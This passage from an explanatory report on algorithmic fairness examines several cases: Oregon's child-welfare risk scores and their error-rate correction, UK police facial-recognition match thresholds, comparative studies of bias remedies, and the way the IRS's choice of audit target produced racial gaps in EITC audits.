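The predictions used more than 180 variables from child-welfare records, including the child's race or ethnicity. A screener saw two scores from 1 to 4 for each child about nine seconds after entering the details of a call. A score of 1 meant a probability in the lowest tenth, and a 4 meant one in roughly the highest twentieth. Scores of 3 and 4 both meant above-average risk. The screener then decided whether to send the report for investigation.

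### What the fairness correction changed

The developers saw no realistic way to remove race from the data, because inputs such as the number of earlier reports can be proxies for it. So they measured the errors for each group and corrected them.

According to slides for the Oregon Legislature, there was no significant bias in which reports staff had chosen to investigate. A model with very unequal errors could therefore have introduced a disparity into decisions that had shown little.

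Oregon DHS chose to equalize both false positive and false negative rates, which it called error rate balance. It chose this definition because it covers both possible outcomes, while equal opportunity covers only one and demographic parity covers neither. This is a sensible choice for a hotline, since a wrong high score can send investigators to a family that doesn't need them and a wrong low score can leave a child in danger.

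The developers preferred post-processing partly because it works with any kind of model and makes the correction easy to understand. They used an optimization program to set new thresholds between the four score levels for each racial or ethnic group, bringing the groups' error rates closer together while keeping predictions accurate and the thresholds near their original values. They sought only approximate balance, so they could use fixed thresholds instead of randomized ones.

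The table gives the developers' results for the removal model, which they tested on past reports. They labelled the groups only with codes, which presumably stand for Black (BL), Hispanic (HS), Native American (NV), and white or Asian (WA). "High" means a score of 3 or 4.

| Group | Wrongly scored high, before | Wrongly scored high, after | Wrongly scored low, before | Wrongly scored low, after |
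|---|---|---|---|---|
| BL | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| HS | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| NV | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| WA | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All children | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

The developers measured balance by dividing the lower error rate by the higher one for every pair of groups and taking the smallest result. This ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.76, where 1 means equal error rates. Accuracy fell from 81% to 79%, which they considered a minimal loss.

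The correction reduced false positives only for the NV group and increased them for all the others. The BL group's false positive rate, the lowest before the correction, rose by two fifths, but the model missed fewer BL children who were later removed from home. People who know only that the tool has a "fairness correction" might wrongly expect it to have protected Black families from needless investigations.

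The developers could have achieved equalized odds without more false alarms overall by choosing a lower false positive rate and accepting more missed removals. Instead, their adjustment raised the share of children with a removal score of 3 or 4 from 21% to 24%, although one purpose of the tool was to reduce needless investigations.

Group thresholds also change what a score means. If one group has a lower threshold than another, two children can both score 3 even though the model gives them different probabilities of removal. Oregon DHS published outcomes at each score only for all children combined. The removal rate among children who scored 3 barely changed, from 17% before the correction to 16% after it, but a screener could not tell from these figures what a 3 meant for a particular child.

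The correction also treated every past removal as the right outcome. The department said it aimed to keep historical bias out of the tool, but balanced error rates would not show whether officials had removed Native American children more readily than others in the same circumstances.

### The developers' view of the limits, and the end of the tool

The developers acknowledged that the records probably contained errors and bias, and wrote that a prediction should never be "the sole driving force behind critical decisions". They also worried that screeners could undo the correction. A screener who saw a score from 1 to 100 might apply personal thresholds, such as 40 for girls and 50 for boys. To prevent this, the developers showed only four levels, and only after the screener had entered the details of the report. They also planned to monitor the data entered, in case screeners omitted or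 changed facts to get the score they wanted.

The department expected the tool and other screening changes to reduce the disproportionate placement of children of color by December 2019, but warned that the effect of any single change might be hard to identify. The state had just merged its local hotlines into one and hired about 70% of the new hotline's staff from outside child welfare. The published error rates come from historical reports on 144,166 children, so they do not show whether the tool changed which families staff investigated.

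Oregon stopped using the tool in 2022, about a month after the similar Pennsylvania tool was criticized for bias. The department's press secretary told Willamette Week (2022) that Oregon had adjusted its own algorithm to account for racial bias. The state did not disclose why it dropped the tool, according to the news summary *Child-Welfare Agency Drops AI*. The AI Incident Database's *Oregon Department of Human Services* entry says the replacement process was reportedly meant to reduce disparities. If so, officials may have come to doubt that corrected scores were the best way to treat families equally. The decision does not show that the correction failed technically, because nobody can judge that without error rates from live use.

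### Raising one threshold for everybody

Group thresholds would be hard to use in a police face search because officers often start with a picture of someone they can't identify. Raising the threshold for everyone needs no information about race or sex.

UK police can compare such a picture with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database, and do so around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system. The software, made by Cognitec, gives each photo a similarity score and lists the best candidates that meet the threshold. A trained user and then an investigator must review the candidates. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence.

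The Home Office commissioned tests of the software and published them in December 2025. For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. They measured two rates:

- The true match rate is the share of searches that find the right person when that person is in the database.
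- The false match rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the right person is not in the database.

A false match can harm the person in the custody photo, who may become a suspect, and who usually has the same race and sex as the person in the search image. The laboratory found these false match rates:

| Search images of | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
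| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Women | 41.7% | 18.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Men | 23.2% | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Asian people | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black people | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White people | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
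| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gap between the rates for Black and white people shrinks from 39 percentage points at a threshold of 0.70 to about 5 at 0.80 and zero at 0.90. But the ratio between the rates first grows, from about four at 0.70 to ten at 0.75 and more than a hundred at 0.80. The software tends to rate two different Black women as more alike than two different white men, so as the threshold rises, false matches of white men disappear first and those of Black women last. Once the threshold is above the score of every false match, none remain and the groups' rates are equal.

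A strict threshold also discards some correct matches that have low scores. In the true match rates below, a search counts as successful if the right person was among the top two candidates.

| Search images of | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| Asian people | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Black people | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 86.9% |
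| White people | 99.7% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 96.9% | 91.3% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminates the false matches, but it replaces the racial gap in false matches with a gap in missed ones. The search fails to find 13% of Black people in the database, compared with 9% of white people and 2% of Asian people. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved or a missing person unidentified.

In principle, separate thresholds for each group could have kept more correct matches. In this test, a threshold of 0.85 for Black women would have given a false match rate of 1.2% and a true match rate of 98.0%, while a threshold of 0.75 for white men would have given rates of 1.6% and 99.3%. But someone would have to judge the race and sex of the unknown person in every image, and a wrong guess would lead to the wrong threshold.

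### Why the police went back to the lower threshold

Internal documents cited by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to return wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policing across the UK, then ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

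That is a far bigger loss than one would expect from the laboratory's test, in which a threshold of 0.85 removed nearly all false matches and still found more than 97% of the people who were in the database.

One possible reason is image quality. The volunteers' photos were in focus and generally good, though often unevenly lit. Police often search with images from security cameras or doorbells, and even correct matches for these may score low. Another possible reason is that many of the lost leads were wrong. If the person in an image has never been in custody, every candidate is a false match. The live database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, so it contains many more people who might resemble a stranger.

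If image quality was the main reason, the higher threshold made police lose many useful leads, but if most of the lost leads were wrong, it saved them work and protected innocent people. The figures of 56% and 14% include both correct and incorrect potential matches, so they don't show which explanation is right. The police could have investigated this by checking a sample of the discarded candidates against cases where they later identified the person.

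The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the journalists which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. If this figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold was probably 0.80 or lower, where the false match rate for Black women is at least 9.9%. The department said the problem occurred "in a limited set of circumstances".

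The mix of people police search for also affects who appears in false matches. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. White men would then account for about 69% of searches but 29% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, while Black women would account for about 1% of searches and 9% of those false matches. The laboratory noted that the mix of search images can matter more than the algorithm's bias, so the groups police search for most often can face more false matches even with unbiased software.

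Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only late that month, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

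### The replacement algorithm and the 2026 inspection

Better software can make it much easier to choose a threshold. The Home Office bought a replacement from Idemia, and the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested it on images from the same collection. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the software found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches, for all groups, at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's own scale. Thresholds in that range are above the scores of all false matches and below the scores of all correct ones, so police don't have to miss correct matches to avoid false ones. This may not hold for blurred images and a much larger database.

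An upgrade might also have helped. The police database used version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when 5.9 was available. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions had significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

London's Metropolitan Police scans crowds with live cameras that run on different software, and a single threshold has worked better in tests of that system. At a threshold of 0.6 or above, it had very few false matches and no statistically significant differences by race, age or sex. But the MCTD, a research center at the University of Cambridge, pointed out that the force had used a threshold of 0.55 in ten trials between 2016 and 2019, before these tests.

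The Home Office planned to test the Idemia software in early 2026 and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use face searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). It is unclear whether any force had switched to the Idemia software by then.

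The inspectors also found weaknesses in the human checks, which the Home Office had presented as the main protection against bias. Some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead, and others acted on matches without enough further checking. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. Some users uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, which made the results less reliable.

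The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published the same month, sets out the government's plans for a law on police use of facial recognition and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Until such a body exists, police chiefs can lower the threshold without telling the public, as they did in 2024.

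## Comparing the methods on the same data

Each case so far involved one or two remedies on one system, so we can't tell whether another remedy would have worked better. Researchers have also compared remedies on the same data. In the largest such comparison, the simple remedy of choosing the model with the most accurate scores and then setting a separate threshold for each group did at least as well as every other remedy tested. In tests on public programs, this barely reduced accuracy. But these tests measured accuracy against recorded labels, which may be wrong. Other tests show that a remedy can narrow a gap on randomly chosen test cases but widen it on cases from a later year.

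### The trade-off curve

Developers can usually narrow the gap between groups by accepting a less accurate model. A trade-off curve, also called a Pareto frontier, shows the highest accuracy they can reach for each size of gap. A model below the curve is a poor choice because some other model is more accurate without a larger gap. The choice between two models on the curve depends on the developers' priorities, since neither is better in general.

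On the invented benefits office's curve, the loss is 805 with a five-point gap in flag rates and 820 with no gap. Suppose a supplier offers a method with a loss of 810 and a five-point gap. That is worse than the office's own method, which has a loss of 805 at the same gap. The supplier's method would seem better if it were compared with the office's zero-gap model.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier research was distorted because it compared methods that left different gaps in error rates between groups. Standard software for setting group thresholds removes the whole gap, while most other methods leave part of it.

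Earlier comparisons also used different underlying models. If the supplier's method had a loss of 795 at a five-point gap, it would beat the office's 805, but perhaps only because the supplier's scores predict errors better. The office might then do just as well by setting its own group thresholds on those scores.

Cruz and Hardt compare the methods using a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, drop the fairness requirement, and choose the group thresholds that make it most accurate. The resulting accuracy shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They can then set new thresholds on the best scores for any size of gap between groups, and compare every method at the same gap.

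### A test of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets with between 49,000 and 2.3 million rows each. Five came from a 2018 US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and health insurance coverage. The main tests compared four racial groups. They measured the gap between groups as the largest difference between any two in either the false positive or the false negative rate, so the target was equalized odds.

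Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each of 20 methods on each census dataset. Four methods were ordinary models without a fairness correction. The others combined such models with pre-processing, which changes the training data, or with constrained training, including both versions of the reductions method. They then picked the model with the most accurate scores, ignoring fairness, and set a separate threshold for each group, repeating this for a range of gaps between groups.

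On every dataset, the resulting curve matched or beat those of all the other models, within the margin of error. Constrained training came closest, though the main reductions method took about ten times as long to train as the same model without constraints. Pre-processing did poorly. One such method achieved small gaps, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

The result fits the theorem by Hardt and colleagues that group thresholds are nearly optimal when the scores are close to the best possible predictions. Modern tree-based models probably come close on tabular data, which is what most agencies have. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

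On three of the five census datasets, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate scores, perhaps because these methods use more computing time or learn more about small groups. An agency can therefore try several training methods and set the thresholds last.

The comparison covers only error rates and leaves out the Kamiran and Calders weights, which makes it less useful for public bodies. An agency that does not know applicants' groups, or may not lawfully use them, has to choose among the methods that do not require them.

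The finding also contradicts the common view, expressed by Ferrara, that constrained training typically offers the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, found that remedies applied during training were the most common in 204 software projects that used fairness tools. Developers often did not know how to use the tools effectively or check the results.

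### Different winners for different measures

Group thresholds do not always perform best. *FairRF* (2026) counted how often each method reached the trade-off curve under three fairness measures. Re-weighting combined with logistic regression did best for demographic parity, while a random forest with outputs adjusted after training did best for the average gap in true and false positive rates. No method clearly led for equal opportunity.

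This pattern makes sense because the standard weights are designed only to equalize flag rates. Re-weighting also succeeded with a simple, inflexible model, whereas Saini and colleagues found no significant benefit from the standard weights in random forests. But group thresholds can do well on flag rates too. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 combinations of two thresholds on a single census income dataset, and the best of them clearly beat the one other method tested, which balances accuracy and fairness during training.

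The benefit of searching for better weights also depends on the fairness goal. When Saini and colleagues used accuracy as the other goal, evolved weights helped far more often with demographic parity than with false negative rates. The difference was smaller when they replaced accuracy with a measure of how well the model ranks people, with evolved weights beating both alternatives on seven of the eleven datasets for demographic parity and on five for false negative rates. Across all the results, the benefit of evolved weights varied significantly with the choice of fairness measure but not with the choice of performance measure.

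A small example from the same study shows how a trade-off curve can mislead. One model accepts neither of the two applicants in group A and three of the four in group B, a gap in acceptance rates of 75 percentage points. A second model accepts nobody in A and only one applicant in B. The gap falls to 25 points, and accuracy stays at four correct decisions out of six because the second model corrects one wrong acceptance but adds one wrong rejection. The curve shows this as an improvement, although nobody in A is better off. A comparison should therefore report each group's acceptance rate as well as the gap between them.

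### Public programs with few places

Public agencies can often help or inspect only a fixed number of cases, but the benchmark datasets leave out this limit. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, tested group thresholds under such limits. They had worked with the agencies on the first three problems below, and built the fourth from public data.

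| Program | What the model predicts | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | 500 people | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Safety violation within a year | 500 properties | Higher- and lower-income neighborhoods |
| Dropout prevention in El Salvador | Student does not return next year | 10,000 students | Students old for their grade and others |
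| Support for school projects on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose | Project not fully funded within four months | 1,000 projects | Schools with more and less poverty |

Selection for these programs is meant to help people, so the researchers compared recall, the share of cases in need that a program reaches (one minus the false negative rate). Without a correction, recall in Kansas was 50% higher for white people, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250%.

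Rodolfa and colleagues used one period's data to calculate how many places each group needed for equal recall, then applied those numbers to a later period. This greatly reduced the gaps in recall. In all four programs, precision changed by less than one percentage point, and the changes were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

An example shows how a program can equalize recall with little loss of precision. Suppose the program has 500 places, and each of two groups, A and B, includes 1,000 people who need one. The model correctly selects 180 people in A and 120 in B, so precision is 60%. The program then drops the 60 lowest-scoring people selected in A and adds the 60 highest-scoring people not selected in B. If 50% of those dropped and 48% of those added need a place, A loses 30 correct selections and B gains about 29. Recall is then about 15% in both groups, and precision falls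 only to 59.8%.

When places are scarce, many people just below the cut-off need help almost as much as those just above it. The correction would reduce precision more if the model predicted need poorly in B. If only 20% of the people added needed help, the program would have to swap about 86 people, and precision would fall to 55%. Rodolfa and colleagues also expected a larger loss of precision in programs with more places. But when they varied the number of places in Kansas, precision was essentially the same with and without the correction at every number they tried.

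In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) then tested other remedies on the same four programs.

| Remedy | Effect on the gap in recall | Effect on precision |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the protected characteristic | Smaller in two programs, unchanged in San Jose, slightly larger in Kansas | Moderate loss in El Salvador |
| Six ways of resampling the training data | Often smaller in two programs, but no fair result in Kansas or San Jose | Inconsistent |
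| Constrained training | Slightly smaller in three programs, larger in El Salvador | No consistent gain |
| Choosing the fairest of many ordinary models | Still 27% in Kansas, no improvement in San Jose | Loss of nearly half for DonorsChoose |
| Group thresholds | Gone in most cases | Negligible loss |

Adding group thresholds to any of the other remedies made the results fairer, but no more precise than using thresholds alone.

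Constrained training failed for much the same reason as in the simulated tax audits. The constraint did not apply to the short list of highest scores that the program would use. Group thresholds, which had also failed in some of the audit tests, worked here because Rodolfa and colleagues divided the final places between the groups, so the correction applied to the people the program would select.

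### Accuracy on the records and accuracy in truth

These small losses are consistent with how optimization works. A fairness limit only removes models from the search, so if the most accurate model breaks the limit, the best permitted model must be less accurate on the recorded labels. This reasoning doesn't determine the size of the loss, which in the worked example was one correct selection out of 300. Normal variation from year to year would easily hide a loss that small.

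The argument also applies only to the data used in the search. Cruz and Hardt found that, on new cases, some models trained with fairness methods were slightly more accurate than unconstrained models.

If the labels are biased, a fairness constraint can reduce accuracy measured against those labels while improving accuracy measured against the correct ones. Blum and Stangl (2019) proved in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can happen with equal opportunity, the requirement that qualified people in each group be equally likely to be accepted.

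Suppose 800 people in group A and 200 in group B apply for a grant, and half of each group qualifies. With the information available, the best possible rule accepts half of each group and is wrong about 20% of applicants, 160 in A and 40 in B. But staff have wrongly recorded half of the qualified people in B as unqualified.

On these records, the best rule makes 70 mistakes in B, while rejecting everyone in B makes only 50, so a model trained without the constraint rejects the whole group. With the constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, which would add 240 mistakes there. Training therefore selects the best rule, which meets the constraint even on the biased records because it accepts 80% of the people recorded as qualified in each group.

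| Training | Mistakes according to the records | True mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 210 | 260 |
| Equal opportunity | 230 | 200 |

The constraint adds 20 recorded mistakes but prevents 60 real ones. The proof also covers records that are missing some people in B. The constraint works however common these faults are, provided that B makes up no more than a third of the population, the best rule is wrong less than a quarter of the time, and some correctly labelled qualified people remain in the records.

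Other remedies recover the best rule less reliably. Re-weighting works if qualified people are either missing or mislabelled, but can fail if both problems occur. Equalized odds works only if they are missing. Demographic parity fails when they are missing, because their absence from the records changes the flag rates.

Blum and Stangl make three strong assumptions: the groups truly qualify at the same rate, the best rule is equally accurate for both, and the mislabelling is random among qualified people in group B. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and constraints, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair to begin with.

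In a benefits check, the equivalent problem is that staff wrongly record errors against honest people in one group, and the equivalent constraint would equalize false positive rates. An agency cannot tell from its records alone whether it has this problem, because the constraint appears only to reduce accuracy when measured against them. It needs independent evidence, such as a careful review of randomly chosen cases by staff who do not know each applicant's group. The comparisons by Cruz and Hardt and by Rodolfa and colleagues measured accuracy against recorded outcomes, so they could not have detected any gain from correcting for wrong records.

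### The Bristol test on a later year

Benchmark tests often split one dataset at random, so the training and test cases come from the same period, but an agency trains a model on past cases and uses it on future ones. Bo, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models both ways in *Failing on Bias Mitigation*, using public data from Bristol, in south-west England. The models, built for research, predicted crime rates in the city's 34 wards (local voting areas) from data on population, jobs and schools.

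The researchers compared the average prediction error in wards where a racial or religious group made up a high share of residents with the error in wards where its share was low. They tried four remedies:

- duplicating examples from the less common type of ward
- blending pairs of examples into new ones
- adding random noise to duplicated examples
- giving the less common type of ward more weight

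A remedy counted as effective if it narrowed the gap by more than 25%. Bo and colleagues reported results for 64 combinations for each way of splitting the data, covering four types of model and four racial or religious groups. Remedies were effective in three combinations when the models were trained on data from 2016–2021 and tested on data from 2022, and in six when the data were split randomly.

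The remedies mostly failed in both tests, and the difference between three and six could be chance. Some individual results differed much more between the tests. For a neural network, adding noise narrowed the gap between wards with many and few Chinese residents by 19% with the random split but widened it by 84% on the later year, 2022. This reversal was not visible in overall accuracy, as the models explained 91–94% of the variation in crime rates in 2022, slightly more than the 89–91% with a random split.

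Bo and colleagues blame the failure on distribution shift. About 58% of the inputs changed significantly between 2016 and 2022. The government changed the rules for free school meals in 2018, and the share of eligible pupils then rose. Covid lockdowns temporarily reduced crime. The race and religion data came from the 2021 census, so they could not reflect year-to-year population changes. Duplicating or blending old examples cannot reproduce conditions that first appear in the test year. The explanation is plausible, but the study does not separate the effects of these changes from other causes of failure.

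A random split may also make the test too easy. The dataset has 2,481 rows for 34 wards over seven years, or about ten per ward per year. Rows about the same ward in the same year could therefore end up in both the training and test data.

A high benchmark score is good evidence that a method works well on data from one population, but weaker evidence that it will work next year. Agencies can get better evidence by testing on their most recent period, as Rodolfa and colleagues did. Group thresholds still worked in those tests, partly because the researchers retrained the models for each period and fixed the number of places for each group. A fixed score cut-off could have selected too many or too few people as scores changed. The Bristol study did not test group thresholds, so the failures it found do not contradict this result.

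### Combined and small groups

Bo and colleagues also found that testing one characteristic at a time can miss large differences. In one test with a neural network, the average error differed by only 0.04 crimes per 1,000 people between wards with high and low shares of African residents. They then also divided the wards by religion. Among wards with many African residents, the error differed by 5.07 between those with high and low shares of Muslims, compared with only 0.52 among wards with few African residents.

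The researchers interpret this as hidden unfairness to African residents. But their data describe wards, not individuals, and dividing 34 wards by two characteristics can leave very few in each category. The result shows that a small gap on one characteristic is not enough to call a model fair, but not how the model would treat African Muslims.

Remedies are also less reliable for small groups. In Kansas, Hispanic people made up about 11% of each cohort, and the correction worked less consistently for them than for Black people. Rodolfa and colleagues also tried choosing a separate model for each group. This worked less well for Hispanic people until the researchers raised the group's share of the data above 20%, probably because a model can look best by luck when a group is small.

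Leaving small groups out of a test can hide large gaps between groups. In the income data that Cruz and Hardt used, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups. The gap was 16 points when they included only the two largest groups, white and Black people.

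## Changing what a system predicts or uses: tax audits, hospital care and kidney waiting lists

Re-weighting, constraints and group thresholds all leave the model's target unchanged, even when a model that predicts it perfectly would serve the wrong goal.

Suppose the invented benefits office wants to recover as much overpaid money as it can with 100 checks. The 300 errors in group A cost it $200 each, and the 100 errors in group B cost it $1,500 each. Its model identifies every application with an error but does not estimate the amount. If the office picks at random among those applications, it will check about 75 from group A and 25 from group B, and recover about 75 × $200 + 25 × $1,500 = $52,500. If the model also predicted the amount, the office could check all 100 applications with errors in group B and recover $150,000.

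Comparing the first model's error rates across groups would not have revealed the problem. The model finds a quarter of the errors in each group and wrongly flags nobody, so it satisfies both equalized odds and equal precision. The office needs to change what the model predicts.

The IRS faced a similar choice when it audited low-income American workers, and the target it chose contributed to a large racial gap in audits. A hospital algorithm also had a poorly chosen target. In kidney medicine, the problem was the use of the patient's race as an input, and the US transplant network did more than remove it.

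### A tax credit and its audits

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) supplements the earnings of low- and middle-income American workers. It is refundable, so a family whose credit exceeds its tax bill receives the difference in cash. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014 the maximum credit ranged from $496 for a worker without children to $6,143 for one with three or more.

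To claim a child, a taxpayer must be related to the child in one of several specified ways and live with the child for more than half the year. The rules are complicated, and roughly a quarter of the money is paid improperly.

The IRS conducts most audits of claimants by mail. In about two thirds of cases it audits them before paying the refund, and people who never reply usually lose the benefit they claimed. An audit can therefore cost an eligible family money it is counting on.

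In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although its selection process did not consider race. The team, which included IRS and Treasury staff, used 148 million tax returns for 2014, about 780,000 ordinary audits, and the nearly 72,000 random audits from the tests of fairness constraints.

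### Measuring a gap without data on race

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each person is Black from first name, last name and neighborhood. Their formula multiplies four numbers:

P(Black | names, place) ∝ P(first name | Black) × P(last name | Black) × P(place | Black) × P(Black)

They calculated the same product for non-Black people and scaled the two results to add up to one. The formula assumes that names and neighborhood are unrelated within each racial group. This is probably untrue, so they tested the estimates on about 2.5 million taxpayers they could match to North Carolina voter records, where most people state their race. The estimates were reasonably accurate.

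Turning probabilities into audit rates is harder. Elzayn and colleagues used two methods that err in opposite directions. An invented example shows why. Two neighborhoods have 1,000 taxpayers each, and 80% of the first and 20% of the second are Black. The tax agency audits 3% of Black taxpayers and 1% of others, plus another 0.3% of everyone in the first neighborhood. The true rates are 3.24% for Black taxpayers and 1.06% for others, a gap of 2.18 percentage points. But a researcher who knows taxpayers' neighborhoods and not their race sees only each neighborhood's audit rate, 2.9% in the first and 1.4% in the second.

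| Method | What it does | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted averages | Counts each person in the first neighborhood as 80% Black and 20% non-Black, and the reverse in the second | 0.90 points |
| Straight line | Extends the trend between the neighborhoods to places that are 0% and 100% Black | 2.50 points |

Weighted averages mix the groups together and so understate the gap. The straight line overstates it because it attributes the extra audits in the first neighborhood to race. The North Carolina records suggested that both errors occurred in the real data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

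The weighted averages gave national audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate gave a gap of 1.34 points. Elzayn and colleagues found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

In the researchers' main breakdown, 70% to 73% of the racial gap in audit rates comes from unequal rates among EITC claimants, though other breakdowns put that share anywhere from 32% to 83%. Only about a fifth of the gap in the main breakdown arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more often. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap was widest among unmarried men with dependents, at more than four percentage points.

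### Why the target produces the gap

The IRS selected about three quarters of the EITC returns it audited through a program called the Dependent Database. The program checks returns against records of births and child custody, gives suspicious ones a risk score and automatically selects those with the highest scores. It looks for people who claim refundable credits they are not entitled to, which is only one way to underpay tax.

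In a hypothetical example, a woman wrongly claims a niece who lives elsewhere and receives $5,000 too much in credits. A business owner hides most of his business income, so he appears poor enough for the EITC. He receives $2,000 in credits and avoids $10,000 in other tax. A system that looks for overclaimed credits ranks the woman first, while one that looks for all unpaid tax ranks the business owner first.

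Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate audit selection under both targets among EITC claimants, keeping the overall audit rate at 1.45%. For each target they tried a perfect ranking, based on what the auditors had found, and a realistic one, based on a random forest's predictions.

| Target | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpayment per audited return | Audited returns that understate business income |
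|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overclaimed credits, perfect ranking | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| All unpaid tax, perfect ranking | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |
| All unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |

The model that predicts overclaimed credits produces audit rates close to the actual ones of 3.00% and 1.04%. The IRS keeps its formula confidential, so this resemblance is indirect evidence that the target matters. The evidence is still fairly strong, because the simulated model used largely the same information.

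Different kinds of error explain the reversal. The random audits found a wrongly claimed dependent on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure contributes to the gap. Black Americans are less likely to marry, and someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally cannot claim the partner's child, even when helping to support that child. But the amount overclaimed is capped at the maximum credit, while hidden business income has no cap, and the claimants who hide the most of it are disproportionately non-Black.

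The researchers grouped claimants by how much tax they had underpaid and found that the IRS had audited Black claimants more often in every group, so larger underpayments by Black claimants do not explain the gap either.

Imperfect prediction also widens the gap in simulated audit rates under both targets. When the target is overclaimed credits, Black claimants face 1.9 times the audit rate of other claimants under a perfect ranking and 2.6 times under predictions. When the target is all unpaid tax, the gap reverses, and other claimants face 2.2 times the rate of Black claimants under a perfect ranking and 3.8 times under predictions. One likely cause under the current target is missing data, because birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack information about the father. An agency that changes its target still has to check how the new model's errors affect each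 group.

### When silence counts as an error

Another flaw in the records the IRS learns from is that they count an audit as having changed the return when the taxpayer does not reply before a refund is paid. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the agency relies on such results to plan future audits. The IRS also judges the Dependent Database mainly by its "no-change rate", the share of audits that find nothing to correct.

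Each year from 2017 to 2022, between 25% and 36% of the program's audits ended because the taxpayer didn't respond. IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A system rewarded for avoiding audits that end with no change in tax may therefore learn to select people who don't answer letters, including some who are entitled to the credit they claimed.

IRS officials replied that earlier research did not suggest that many non-respondents were eligible. They also estimated that non-response inflates the apparent error rate to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If so, non-response explains little of the racial gap. However, the agency had not done the simple check of calculating a no-change rate without these cases.

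GAO found signs of neglect in the software too. Some risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001. Under certain conditions, a return could receive a lower risk score than another even though it broke all the same rules and more.

### What a different target would cost

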